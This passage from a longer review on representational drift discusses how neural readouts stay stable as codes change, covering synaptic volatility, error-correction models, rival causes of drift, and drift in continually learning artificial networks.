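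If synaptic volatility favors these robust solutions, this may be one reason the distances between codes outlasted the tuning of single neurons in recordings such as those of Peters and colleagues, since rotations and reflections preserve those distances. It would not explain how the mouse's behavior stays the same, because a rotation can make the output of a fixed readout completely wrong.

A readout that subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's gives 3 at the place with the code (3, 0), where the mouse should turn left, and −3 at the place with the code (0, 3), where it should turn right. If the codes rotate by a quarter turn, to (0, 3) and (−3, 0), the output is −3 at both places, so the mouse always turns right. If they rotate by a half turn, to (−3, 0) and (0, −3), the outputs are −3 and 3, so the mouse turns the wrong way at both places.

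Rotating the readout's weights along with the code solves the problem. The quarter turn changes the weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and the outputs are 3 and −3 again. In general, if w is the list of readout weights and a the code for a place, then

(Qw) · (Qa) = w · a

A fixed readout remains correct for every possible code only if the rotation leaves its weight vector w unchanged, which means that all of the drift is in the readout's null space. Evidence of a rotation is therefore not enough to show that the output stays stable. One also has to know whether the rotation changes the direction that later neurons read and, if it does, whether their weights rotate with it.

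Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) view preserved geometry more favorably in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*. They review theories in which tables of similarity between codes help predict how a very wide network's performance develops during learning, even if single neurons change completely. But these theories describe networks whose readouts are also learning, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that the statistics that predict performance do not capture every property of the neural code.

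Stable behavior also does not require the distances between internal codes to stay the same. When a doubles and b halves, all these distances double but the output does not change. In the random walks that Braun and colleagues simulated, the similarities between codes fluctuated unpredictably unless the network was restricted to the robust solutions.

### How much parietal drift a readout tolerates

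How long a fixed readout would last in a real brain depends on the direction of drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* reports that drift in the mouse visual cortex over several days was strongly biased toward the directions in which the population was already most active. The estimate of 0.03 for 1,000 neurons is therefore too low if the readout relies on those directions and too high if it avoids them.

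In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) measured how drift affects a readout in the parietal recordings from the T-maze. They used linear decoders to estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading rather than which way it would turn. A decoder trained and tested on the same day misjudged position by about 47 centimeters on average in a 4.5-meter maze, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing. They then tested several kinds of readout on neurons they could follow for one to two weeks, 101 to 146 in each of four mice.

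A single set of weights fitted to all the days together did much better than weights fitted to one day. It was only slightly less accurate than new weights fitted each day, though the difference was statistically significant. It also did better than the same kind of readout did on simulated data in which the code drifted at random. But finding these weights required recordings from every day in the study, and on the first day a brain does not have data on how its code will drift over the next two weeks.

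One possible reason the fixed readout did well is that drift was concentrated in relatively few directions. In three of the four mice, simulated drift matched the results when Rule and colleagues restricted it to 14 to 26 directions, about a fifth of the total. If drift is concentrated this way, a readout can avoid most of its effect by relying on the other directions.

Most of the drift did little harm to the fixed readout, but some of it changed the part of the code that the readout needs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, drift had an alignment of 0.15 with the directions that carried information about position, while random drift would seldom exceed about 0.07. Drift was more closely aligned with ordinary variation between trials, at 0.36.

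#### Small adjustments to the weights

Rule and colleagues next let the readout's weights change from one session to the next and penalized large changes. Changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the accuracy of new weights fitted each day. This calculation gives the amount of change needed but does not show how a neuron would find the right adjustments.

To test one possibility, they used a simple learning rule that updates each weight during the session:

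Δw = η · e · h

Here e is the difference between the mouse's actual and estimated positions, h is the activity of the neuron that supplies the synapse, and η is the learning rate. If the estimate is too low, the rule strengthens the synapses from active neurons. With weight changes of about 10% a day, the rule kept the error in one mouse at 47 centimeters, within 3% of the error of the fixed readout fitted to all days. For simulated random drift, the same accuracy would have required weight changes of 93% a day.

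Larger populations need smaller adjustments. When the group combined neurons from several mice into an artificial population of 1,238, the required change fell below 4% a day. A real cortical neuron receives input from even more cells, which makes continual adjustment seem feasible as long as the neuron gets an error signal. In these tests, the experimenters supplied that signal using the mouse's known position.

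Rule and colleagues expect drift to make any fixed readout of this code fail within months, but their recordings cover at most 15 days. Drift caused by changing excitability, as in the model of Haimerl and Machens, might be an exception. It does not change the direction in which each neuron's activity moves the output, so the brain's own readout could stay fixed.

How long a readout lasts may also depend on the variable it decodes. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* describes classifiers trained on the first day of five-day experiments and tested on the later days. They stayed accurate longest for the animal's surroundings and the outcome of a trial, and less long for the movement the animal chose. The same population can therefore support a lasting readout of one variable while a readout of another needs frequent adjustment.

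### Following the code without correct answers

A readout might also be able to follow a drifting code without an outside error signal. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a population in which each neuron responds most to one direction, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Their decoder is given the true directions only on the first day and afterward uses only the neurons' activity.

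Neurons that prefer similar directions tend to fire together, so the correlation between two neurons indicates how far apart their preferences are. But if every preferred direction shifted by 90°, all the correlations would stay the same and every estimate would be wrong by 90°. The decoder solves this rotation problem by combining today's correlations with yesterday's estimates. If most neurons have kept their preferred directions since yesterday, they fix the orientation of the whole map, and the decoder can place the others in relation to them.

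How well an adaptive decoder works depends on how individual neurons change. Micou and O'Leary compared gradual drift, in which every neuron shifts a little each day, with sudden drift, in which a few neurons jump to new preferences and the rest do not change. They set the rates so that both kinds would make a fixed decoder useless after the same number of days. Their adaptive decoder stayed accurate for longer under sudden drift.

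Suppose noise makes each daily estimate of a neuron's preference uncertain by 10°. If 100 neurons each shift by 4.5°, no single shift stands out from the noise. If five neurons jump by 90° and the other 95 do not change, the average change is the same, but the five are easy to identify. The other 95 provide a reliable reference for finding the new preferences of the five that jumped.

More neurons helped with both kinds of drift, partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. But each day's estimates build on the previous day's, so errors can accumulate until even the adaptive decoder fails.

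#### Sudden and gradual changes in the cortex

To test whether drift in the brain is sudden or gradual, Micou and O'Leary reanalyzed the parietal recordings of Driscoll and colleagues and the visual cortex recordings of Marks and Goard. They took pairs of neurons whose activity was correlated in one session and measured how much the correlation had changed since an earlier session. In some pairs it had hardly changed. In the others, sudden drift should produce the full change at once, while gradual drift should produce a change that grows with the time between sessions.

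The analysis attributed 73.6% of the changes in the parietal cortex and 57.8% of those in the visual cortex to sudden drift, each with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The parietal cortex also drifts faster, which fits the idea that areas with fast drift have a greater need for changes that are easy to detect.

The evidence for this idea is weak. The difference between the areas could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the mice did different things in the two experiments. The method may also exaggerate sudden changes where drift is fast, because a gradual change that finishes between two sessions looks like a jump. Micou and O'Leary call their findings preliminary and present the decoder as a benchmark for the best a brain could do, not as a description of what neurons do. To find out whether the brain uses such a method, researchers would have to simultaneously record a drifting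 population and the neurons that read it.

Even if the decoder needs no outside teacher, it still needs a lasting record of its estimates from one day to the next, so that an unbroken series of updates connects today's readout to the first day's correct answers. A self-adjusting readout therefore fits the maintained-function account. Which synaptic processes could do this is a separate question.

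### Familiar inputs and new ones

The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) in the first example give the same output for every possible x. Other sets of weights agree only on the inputs that a network has practiced. Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If x₁ and x₂ are always equal during practice, the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 produces the same output. For example, the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) both give 1 for the input (1, 1). For the new input (1, 0), they give 0.5 and 2, and for (0, 1), they give 0.5 and −1.

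Now let y be how strongly an animal approaches a fruit, x₁ how sweet the fruit smells and x₂ how red it is. If every fruit the animal has met was as red as it was sweet-smelling, an observer could not tell from its responses to them which of the two pairs of weights it had. An animal with the weights (0.5, 0.5) would approach a red fruit with no smell, though less eagerly than usual, whereas one with the weights (2, −1) would avoid it.

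Drift could turn the first animal into the second without changing its behavior toward familiar fruit. As long as the weights add up to 1, the output for every practiced input is correct, so there is no error to correct. Suppose that each weight changes at random by about 0.1 a week, and that feedback then restores the sum to 1 with the smallest possible adjustment. Each week, w₁ still moves by about 0.07. After 50 weeks it has typically moved by

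0.07 × √50 ≈ 0.5

By then, an animal that began at (0.5, 0.5) could easily be at (1, 0) or (0, 1). It would ignore color entirely in one case and smell in the other, but it would still respond to every familiar fruit as it did a year earlier.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. In the networks of Natrajan and Fitzgerald, each neuron has one incoming weight for every input neuron, and each practiced situation fixes at most one combination of those weights. With 100 input neurons and 10 practiced situations, 90 of the 100 independent ways to change a neuron's weights have no effect on its response in any of those situations. Braun and colleagues likewise found that a network's performance on practiced inputs does not limit how it responds to kinds of input it never received.

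Practice is rarely so uniform, however. Some fruits are a little redder than they are sweet-smelling, and extreme weights turn these small differences into larger errors. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each with variance s², the output has variance s²(w₁² + w₂²). That is 0.5s² for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and 5s² for (2, −1). Braun and colleagues proved that, in general, noise in the inputs favors the solutions with the smallest overall response. Feedback from slightly varied practice could therefore keep the weights near (0.5, 0.5), which would also keep the animal's reaction to a smell without a color roughly constant. This works only if the practice varies enough, and the feedback is precise enough, to correct the weights as fast as they drift.

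This limit matters more for values than for most skills. A finch sings the same song all its life, so only that song needs to stay the same. A preference also has to guide choices among things the animal has never encountered, and a person's honesty may matter most in a situation unlike any they have faced before. If the parameters behind a disposition never change, the responses to new cases cannot change either, but a process that restores only the responses to familiar cases could let the responses to new ones change.

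Researchers could test for this kind of hidden change by training many animals with two cues that always appear together. They would test some animals with each cue alone soon after training, and the others after several more months of practice with both cues together. If the parameters are fixed, the two groups should respond similarly to the single cues. If only the practiced responses are maintained, responses to the single cues should vary more among the animals tested later, even though all of them still respond correctly to the familiar pair. Each animal could take the test only once, because the test would make the single cues familiar.

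## Theory of how synapses change and how function is repaired

In the fruit example, the animal's weights changed randomly from week to week. Real synapses also seem to change randomly, even in neurons that aren't learning or have stopped firing. The amount of this change, called synaptic volatility, determines how much repair a disposition needs to last.

### Change that continues without activity

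Researchers can measure volatility by blocking neural activity and recording how much synapses still change. In cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus, spines appeared and disappeared at a combined rate of 32.8% a day. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which trigger much of the brain's activity-dependent plasticity, lowered this rate to 22.0%, so about two thirds of the turnover continued without that plasticity. Raman and O'Leary surveyed this and similar experiments, and in all those that estimated the share of change that did not depend on activity, it was about half or more.

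The cultured spines also kept changing size while the drugs were present. Growth and shrinkage balanced on average, and larger spines changed by larger amounts. The typical daily change was roughly

σ(V) = 0.2V + 0.01

where V is the spine's volume in cubic micrometers. Suppose a spine counts as lost once its volume falls below 0.02. A spine with a volume of 0.05 changes by about 0.02 a day, so it is only 1.5 typical changes away from disappearing. A spine with a volume of 0.3 changes by about 0.07 a day and is four typical changes away. Chance alone can therefore explain a good part of why large spines last longer.

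Small spines change size by smaller amounts than large ones, so they tend to stay small, while large ones soon move to another size. This can explain why small spines outnumber large ones. *Skewed distribution of spines is independent of presynaptic transmitter release* reports a similar spread of sizes in mice whose synapses could not release transmitter, although the average size was different.

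Spines in the adult cortex are much less volatile than those in the cultures. With NMDA receptors blocked, about 8% of the cortical spines disappeared in two weeks, while the cultures lost that share in a day. Slowing the random changes by a factor of 14 raises the expected lifetime of a spine of 0.3 cubic micrometers from 57 days to about 800. If its typical daily change were only 1% of its volume, the expected lifetime would be about 64 years. At such low volatility, some synapses could last for most of a human life, provided that growth and shrinkage balance almost exactly throughout.

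#### Evidence from living animals

*Abnormal intrinsic dynamics of dendritic spines* describes an experiment in which researchers used an implanted device to infuse drugs that suppress firing into the visual cortex of adult mice. According to Raman and O'Leary, spine turnover over two days was 15% in mice with plenty to look at and 8% in mice deprived of visual stimulation. With the drugs, turnover was 7% to 8% in both groups. Activity therefore accounted for about half of the turnover in the stimulated mice and very little in the deprived ones. The device often clogged after a week, so the researchers could not measure slower changes.

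Another method, which needs no drugs, compares the two synapses that a pair of neurons sometimes shares on the same dendrite. Both synapses have the same history of activity, so they would match in size if that history alone determined it. In 124 such pairs from the adult mouse cortex, the volume of one spine explained only 34% of the variation in the volume of the other. Volatility could account for the remaining 66%, though measurement error and differences between the synapses' immediate surroundings would also contribute.

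*Synaptic Tenacity or Lack Thereof* (2018), a review by Ziv and Brenner, concludes that spontaneous processes and the history of activity contribute about equally to synaptic remodeling. The exact share is uncertain because silencing a neuron may itself change its synapses. But even if spontaneous processes caused only a quarter of the change, they would be a serious problem for memory.

#### Volatility compared with learning

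Mongillo and colleagues see this volatility as a fundamental challenge to the synaptic trace theory, which links the stability of a memory to the stability of its synapses. Suppose that learning strengthens a synapse by 20%, and that volatility then changes it by about 5% a day in a random direction. After 16 days, the typical random change is 5% × √16, or 20%, as large as the change from learning.

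A memory spread over many synapses lasts longer. If learning strengthens 100 synapses by 20% each and they fluctuate independently, the typical random change in their average is 2% after 16 days. It takes 1,600 days, or more than four years, to reach 20%, the size of the learned increase. Using more synapses, like using redundant neurons, delays the loss but does not prevent it.

Volatility also does less harm if it mostly affects synapses that matter little. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein, in *Inhibitory connectivity defines the realm of excitatory plasticity*, modeled a cortical network with realistic variation in the strength of its connections. They propose that inhibitory connections largely determine how much the excitatory ones can alter the network's activity. Such a network could keep its function while its spines turn over, as long as its inhibitory synapses were stable enough.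 This account still relies on fixed parameters, but places them in inhibitory synapses, which spine imaging cannot detect. The inhibitory synapses that Klimmt and colleagues followed would fit it only in part, since those on the cell body disappeared faster than spines did.

### Noise against correction

A simple equation describes how an error e develops when noise increases it and some process reduces it:

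de = −κe dt + σ dB

The term σ dB is the noise, where B is a random walk whose variance grows by 1 each day and σ scales it. The term −κe dt is the correction, which reduces the error e at a rate κ. If κ is 0.1 per day, the correction removes about a tenth of the error each day.

Without correction (κ = 0), the variance of the error after t days is σ²t, which grows without limit. With correction, an error that starts at zero has the variance

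σ²/(2κ) · (1 − e^(−2κt))

In the exponential, e is the constant 2.718, not the error. Over time, the variance approaches σ²/(2κ), the level at which the correction removes as much variance each day as the noise adds. If σ² is 0.01 per day and κ is 0.1 per day, this limit is 0.05. Without correction, the variance would reach 0.05 in five days.

| Days | Variance without correction | Variance with correction |
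|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| 365 | 3.65 | 0.050 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance. After a year it is about 1.9 without correction and 0.22 with it. If correction stops once the error has settled, for example because an animal no longer practices, the variance grows from 0.05 to 0.35 over the next 30 days, and the typical error rises from 0.22 to 0.59.

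#### What the correction restores

The equation applies to both accounts of lasting behavior, depending on what e measures. If e is the difference between a synapse's present and original strength, correction maintains that strength, which is roughly how the proposed interaction between PKMζ and KIBRA would work. If e is the difference between the network's output and the correct output, correction maintains the function and lets the weights change.

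In the fruit example, κ is above zero for the sum of the two weights but zero for their difference, which does not affect the response to familiar fruit. Suppose κ is 0.1 for the sum and the noise is the same in both. The typical error in the sum then settles at 0.22, while the difference has typically moved by 1.9 after a year and keeps drifting without limit.

### Why stronger correction can make things worse

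In the equation, a larger κ always means a smaller error. But real correction also changes synapses, and a change that is too large can overshoot. It follows, as Raman and O'Leary conclude, that correction should be no larger than the noise.

They treat a network's error as the height of a landscape in which each position is a set of weights. After learning, the network lies near the bottom of a valley, where noise mostly moves it uphill. Correction moves it downhill, but if the valley is narrow, a long step will take it past the bottom and up the other side. Once the error has settled at a steady level, the best size of correction satisfies

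(correction / noise)² = curvature along the noise / curvature along the correction

Curvature here means how sharply the valley's sides rise in a given direction. Suppose that the error depends on the displacements a and b of two weights from their best values:

E = ½(9a² + b²)

The curvature of the loss is 9 in the direction of a and 1 in the direction of b. For noise that affects both weights equally, the average curvature is 5. Correction that follows the steepest way down mainly changes a, because errors in a increase the loss more. If both weights are equally displaced, the curvature in the direction of the correction is about 8.9, so the best correction is √(5/8.9), or about 75%, of the size of the noise. If the curvature were the same in both directions, the best correction would be the same size as the noise.

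Raman and O'Leary checked the result in a simulated network with layers of 12, 20 and 10 neurons. They added random noise to its weights at every step and corrected them using backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributes to the error. As they strengthened the correction, the error first fell and then rose. When they made the correction less accurate, the strength that minimized the error increased, because a less accurate correction has to be larger to give the same benefit.

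They therefore suggest that the large share of change in real synapses that is due to volatility may be a sign that the brain corrects errors precisely. The evidence for this is weak, because volatility would also make up a large share of change in a brain that corrected too little, and cultured neurons have no task to perform correctly. A better test would be whether volatility makes up a smaller share of synaptic change while a circuit is learning than when it is only preserving what it has learned, as they predict.

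The simulation's correction also depends on comparing the network's output with the right answers, which come from a saved copy of the network whose weights never change. A brain would need some other standard for judging its output.

### Where the standard could come from

Reward can correct a mouse's turns in a maze, but it is less obvious what could correct a preference that drifts. If the circuits that evaluate rewards drift together with the preference, an animal may find its new choices as rewarding as its old ones, and there would be no error signal to correct it. The correction could instead come from the memory's own activity, from neurons that still respond as before, or from regularities in the outside world.

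#### Reactivating a memory

Raman and O'Leary cite a model by Fauth and van Rossum in which a network repairs its memories by spontaneously reactivating them. The general idea is that a memory is stored in a cell assembly, a group of neurons with strong connections to one another. When some of these neurons fire, they make the others fire too, and Hebbian plasticity strengthens the connections between them again. This repair works without reward or practice, as long as enough of the assembly is active.

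An assembly must be reactivated before its neurons lose too many inputs. Suppose that each neuron receives input from 30 other members and fires when at least 15 of these inputs are active. If volatility removes five inputs before the next reactivation, the neuron still fires with the others and can regain the lost connections. If it removes 16, the neuron stays silent and drops out. An outside neuron that happens to gain enough inputs from the assembly can join by firing with its members.

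An assembly could replace all its members like this and still act as a unit, but its connections to the rest of the brain would have to change with it. It also has no record of its earlier form, so if it gradually merged with the assembly for another memory, reactivation would strengthen the mixture.

Repair could also come from another brain region. In a model by Acker and colleagues, replay in the hippocampus stabilizes memories in the cortex. The hippocampus then has to preserve its own copy of those memories, which seems difficult if its spines last only a week or two.

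*Stable memory with unstable synapses* adds homeostasis, meaning processes that return neurons or synapses to their usual overall level of activity or strength. In its simulations, a network learned two patterns and its synapses then fluctuated. A brief, incomplete cue could still reactivate either pattern, while an unfamiliar cue produced little response. Homeostasis would keep the network in a state where stored patterns can still be reactivated. It could not have supplied the content of the memory, because an overall level does not show which connections learning had strengthened.

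#### Readouts that teach themselves

A readout neuron's own firing can also guide changes in its synapses. Suppose the neuron fires before left turns because 100 neurons that are active at that time excite it. Each day, five of these neurons fall silent and five others become active in their place. Without plasticity, the readout would lose about half of its input in two weeks (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). With Hebbian plasticity, the 95 remaining neurons make it fire as usual, and its synapses from the five new ones strengthen. After a few months, hardly any of the original inputs are left, but the readout still fires before left turns.

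*Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) describes a model of this kind by Qin and colleagues. Noise and ongoing Hebbian-like learning make the responses of its neurons drift, but the learning keeps the task readout stable.

Self-teaching works only if the readout updates often enough. If the same code kept drifting for 60 days without being used, fewer than 5% of the original inputs would remain, too few to make the readout fire. The mouse should then forget which way to turn, even though the drifting population would still contain that information. If tuning changes mainly during use, as it seems to in CA1, a long break would do much less harm.

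#### Readouts that learn from errors

A readout that receives an error signal can recover from larger changes. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, propose a rule with two parts. One finds the few patterns of shared activity that account for most of the population's variation, and keeps updating them as they change. It uses a form of Hebbian plasticity and needs no correct answers. The other adjusts the weights D that turn these shared patterns into an output:

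ΔD = −η · e · y / |y|²

Here e is the difference between the actual and the correct output, y is the strength of each shared pattern, and η is the learning rate. Dividing by |y|² prevents strong activity from causing overly large adjustments.

With this rule, the readout learned to produce a regular oscillation and to control simulated reaches toward eight targets. The rule needed smaller weight changes and tolerated noisier instruction than rules that used each neuron's activity separately. Restricting learning to a few shared patterns of activity helps because the readout does not learn from patterns that are mostly noise.

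The simulations are a limited test of whether the brain could cope with spontaneous drift, because activity changed mainly when learning altered the feedback to the network, while the connections within it stayed fixed. The rule also assumes that activity changes slowly enough for its first part to keep up. Godin and Thivierge acknowledge that a synapse would not have all the information the second part requires, and they present the rule as an abstract description of what populations of synapses might achieve together.

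#### Regularities in the outside world

Eppler and colleagues suggest that the environment itself can serve as the standard for repair. Without needing a reward, animals learn which things resemble each other or occur together, a process called statistical learning. Eppler and colleagues argue that this learning continues in familiar surroundings, where it counteracts random changes in synapses.

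Suppose that two related sounds each activate 100 of 1,000 neurons in a mouse, and that 40 neurons respond to both. If each group replaces 5% of its members at random every day, the overlap falls to about 11 neurons after a month, close to the 10 expected by chance. The two groups would then no longer reflect the similarity between the sounds. If the mouse keeps hearing sounds with the same relationship, Hebbian plasticity could add some new neurons to both groups and keep the overlap near 40, even after all the original neurons had left.

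The best evidence for such a balance comes from the mouse auditory cortex. Over the long term, pairs of neurons there change in how similarly they respond to sounds and in how much their activity varies together when the sound is the same. Eppler and colleagues report that their model reproduced these changes only when it included both Hebbian plasticity and random changes in synapses. They also cite an experiment in the visual cortex, in which depriving mice of normal visual experience changed the direction of drift but not its amount. Random changes could therefore cause most of the drift, while experience influences its direction.

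Statistical learning would explain why the similarities between the piriform cortex's responses to different odors changed when the mice seldom smelled those odors. However, preserving these similarities is not enough to keep a fixed readout accurate, so statistical learning would have to be combined with a readout that adjusts as the code changes.

It would also be a poor way to preserve some values. An animal can keep learning from its environment that ripe fruit is red, but it can learn to prefer fruit over other food this way only if the two reliably differ in their consequences. If the environment changed, a preference that depended on its regularities would change too.

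### Rival explanations of drift

Synaptic volatility is only one possible cause of representational drift. Other models attribute it to new memories, gradual improvement of the network, or changes in excitability. All of these can make neural codes less similar over time, so a decline in similarity does little to distinguish between them.

#### Storing new memories

If synapses have a limited range of strengths, storing a new memory partly erases older ones. Suppose each memory rewrites a random 2% of a neuron's synapses. After 50 memories, about 36% of the original pattern remains (0.98⁵⁰), and the neuron may respond quite differently to a familiar place. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* fitted a network model of this process to long-term calcium imaging from the mouse hippocampus. Turnover in the network's input synapses was enough to account for the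 observed drift.

According to Eppler and colleagues, the model can also explain why repeated experience speeds up drift in some experiments and slows it in others. The difference depends on how much the animal learns about other things between exposures. Frequent exposure to a familiar odor could restore its code before many other memories had altered it, whereas longer gaps would allow more overwriting.

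The model predicts that drift depends on the number of new memories rather than the number of days. Elyasaf and colleagues found that novel experience reduced drift in the code for a familiar track, which is hard to reconcile with the model's simplest version.

#### Moving toward sparser or more robust solutions

A network may continue to improve after its behavior has stopped changing. In a model by Ratzon and colleagues, which Eppler and colleagues review, a network learns a task quickly, consolidates it more slowly, and then moves among solutions that work equally well. Its activity gradually becomes sparser, with fewer neurons active at once. Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model similarly moves toward solutions that tolerate changes in weights.

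This kind of drift has a direction, so the early and late codes should differ in more than which neurons are active. If the model by Ratzon and colleagues is right, the share of active neurons should fall while performance stays constant. The parietal recordings from the T-maze give little support for this, since the share of neurons with a preferred position stayed the same for weeks. The share of piriform neurons that responded to an odor also hardly changed. Activity could still have become sparser soon after learning, before the recordings of well-trained animals began.

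#### Changing excitability with plastic synapses

A more excitable neuron is more likely to take part when the brain reactivates a memory. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* simulates what happens if synapses are plastic during reactivation. Neurons that belong to the memory fire together with others that happen to be excitable that day. Hebbian plasticity connects the two groups, so some of the excitable neurons become part of the memory. Other neurons join as excitability changes again.

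Because the group of neurons that represents a memory changes gradually in the model, which neurons are active also carries information about when the memory was last active. An output neuron could still read the memory as the group changes, as long as its own synapses were plastic.

According to the model, raising the excitability of randomly chosen neurons just before a mouse revisits a familiar place should make those neurons more likely to respond there. They should remain more likely to respond after their excitability returns to normal, because the visit will have changed their synapses.

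#### Changing excitability with fixed synapses

In the model of Haimerl and Machens, by contrast, such cells should return to their earlier behavior, because no synapse has changed. Their larger simulation has 2,592 neurons and represents images of 13 by 13 pixels. Each neuron has fixed connections that favor edges at a particular angle. Random changes in firing thresholds make neurons fall silent or start responding again, and shift the preferred angles of neighboring neurons.

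Haimerl and Machens compared the simulation with published data from several brain areas. It gave similar results for:

- the share of parietal neurons that start or stop responding during a task
- shifts in preferred angle in the mouse visual cortex and in preferred movement direction in the monkey motor cortex
- the falling similarity of odor codes in the piriform cortex
- the declining accuracy of a fixed decoder in the auditory cortex

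The model is a serious candidate explanation because it matches so many findings with one mechanism. But the modelers can choose how much the thresholds vary, which makes a good match easier to achieve, and models with plastic synapses can produce many of the same changes.

Fixed connections and noisy plasticity differ most clearly in how far they let tuning shift. Fixed connections keep a neuron's preferred angle near a set value, whereas noisy plasticity leaves it free to drift. The noise equation can describe both cases, with κ above zero for fixed connections and κ equal to zero for noisy plasticity.

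Suppose that noise adds a variance of 25 square degrees a day to a neuron's preferred angle, and that κ is 0.03 per day for an anchored neuron. After ten days, the typical shift is about 14° with the anchor and 16° without it, a difference that would be hard to detect. After 100 days, it is about 20° with the anchor and 45° without it. The 45° figure takes into account that an edge looks the same after a 180° turn. Short recordings that find only small shifts are therefore weak evidence for an anchor.

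An anchor should also leave some lasting similarity between the population's early and late responses. The odor recordings fit the model poorly because their fitted curve levels off where early and late responses would be almost unrelated. The stable responses to gratings in the visual cortex fit it better. Changes in excitability could cause much of the drift in one area, and synaptic plasticity could cause much of it in another.

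#### Predictions that separate the models

In their simplest versions, the models make different predictions for animals whose performance on a familiar task stays constant:

| Cause of drift | Effect of learning more elsewhere | Share of neurons that respond | Limit on tuning shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memories | Faster drift | Steady | None |
| Search for sparser solutions | Little | Falls | None |
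| Excitability with plastic synapses | Little | Steady | None |
| Excitability with fixed synapses | Little | Steady | Yes |
| Synaptic volatility | Little | Steady | None |

Volatility and excitability with plastic synapses look the same in the table, but raising the excitability of chosen cells would distinguish between them. The increase should have a lasting effect on which neurons respond only if excitability helps determine which synapses change.

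Even if changes in excitability caused all the drift in some area, the brain would still need some form of repair. Haimerl and Machens's network keeps its output stable because the connections between its neurons are matched to its readout, and the simulations hold those connections fixed. Real synapses fluctuate, so something would have to preserve the match.

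## Drift in artificial networks that keep learning

No one can yet measure all the synapses between a drifting population of neurons and the neurons that receive its signals. In an artificial network, researchers can measure every weight, every unit's activity and every output. They can also save copies of the network during training, test them later on the same inputs, and change only the learning rule.

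Aitken and colleagues showed in 2022 that when networks are trained with added noise, they drift in some of the same ways as the visual cortex, and that the geometry of the drift depends on the kind of noise. In 2023 Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that a two-layer network can drift simply because it keeps learning. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. These adjustments do not quite cancel out, so the weights keep moving even after performance stops improving.

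### Drift caused by inputs the network ignores

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traced part of this movement to inputs that a network has learned to ignore. One of the models uses Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian plasticity. For a single output neuron, the rule is

Δw = η · y · (x − y·w)

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, y the output (each input times its weight, added up) and η the learning rate. Suppose that only the first of two inputs matters, and that learning has set the weights to (1, 0). The input (3, 0) gives an output of 3, the term in brackets is zero, and the weights do not change. The input (0, 1) gives an output of zero, so again nothing changes. But for the input (3, 1) the term in brackets is (0, 1), and with a learning rate of 0.01 the second weight rises from 0 to 0.03. An irrelevant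 input therefore disturbs the weights when it arrives together with a relevant one.

Later inputs tend to reverse this error. In a network with several outputs, however, the repeated disturbances and corrections gradually rotate the code. If the relevant inputs have a variance of 1 and the irrelevant ones a small variance v, the speed of drift is about

D ≈ η³ · v² · (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

for n input dimensions and m outputs. Doubling v makes the code drift four times as fast. With 20 input dimensions, drift is fastest at 10 or 11 outputs and stops at 20, because the network then has nothing left to ignore. Simulations with images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 dimensions, showed a similar rise and fall.

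Random noise in the weights, by contrast, rotates the code equally fast in all directions, and the drift keeps increasing with the number of outputs. Pashakhanloo suggests using these differences to identify the source of drift in animals, for example by varying the number of distracting odors while an animal looks for one particular odor. The equations hold only for linear networks that learn slowly, although a small nonlinear network also drifted faster when its irrelevant inputs varied more.

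### Protecting old tasks while learning new ones

Pashakhanloo's networks keep practicing a single task. When a network instead learns several tasks in sequence, it usually loses the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, compared three ways to prevent this:

- **Anchoring weights.** Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones.
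- **Preserving outputs.** Learning without Forgetting saves a copy of the network before each new task and penalizes differences between the old and new outputs.
- **Replaying examples.** Experience replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training for the new one.

The anchoring method works as the fixed-parameter account describes, and the other two resemble the maintained-function account. Its penalty is

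(λ/2) · Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²

where θ*_k is the value of weight k after an old task, θ_k its present value, F_k its importance and λ the strength of the anchor. In the smallest network, y = b(ax), a change in the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) leaves every output the same. With λ and both importances set to 1, the anchor still charges a penalty of 0.625 for it. Output preservation and replay charge nothing.

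#### Images and cognitive tasks

Si and Qin first trained an image-recognition network on 20 tasks, each with five categories to tell apart. After every task, they showed it the same held-out images from the first task. They repeated this with ten separately initialized networks for each method.

Without protection, the networks quickly forgot earlier tasks. They remembered those tasks best with replay, which used 300 stored images per category. Even with replay, the network's responses to the first task's images became less similar to the original responses with each new task, especially in its later layers. Preserving outputs led to intermediate levels of both forgetting and drift. With anchoring, the responses barely changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin used one very strong anchor, and a weaker one might have allowed more learning.

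They also trained a recurrent network, whose 256 units feed activity back to one another, on 18 short cognitive tasks, such as responding toward a stimulus, responding away from it and comparing two stimuli. With replay, accuracy was at least 0.95 in almost every test of an earlier task. But when the network's activity during the same trial was compared between two stages of training, the correlation fell to 0.59 for stages 17 tasks apart, the largest separation.

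The timing of individual units changed more than their average activity, with correlations of about 0.43 for timing and 0.63 for average activity. In the zebra finch, by contrast, neurons mostly kept their timing, even in the study that reported drift. A network whose behavior stays stable while its code drifts therefore need not drift in the same way as a particular brain area.

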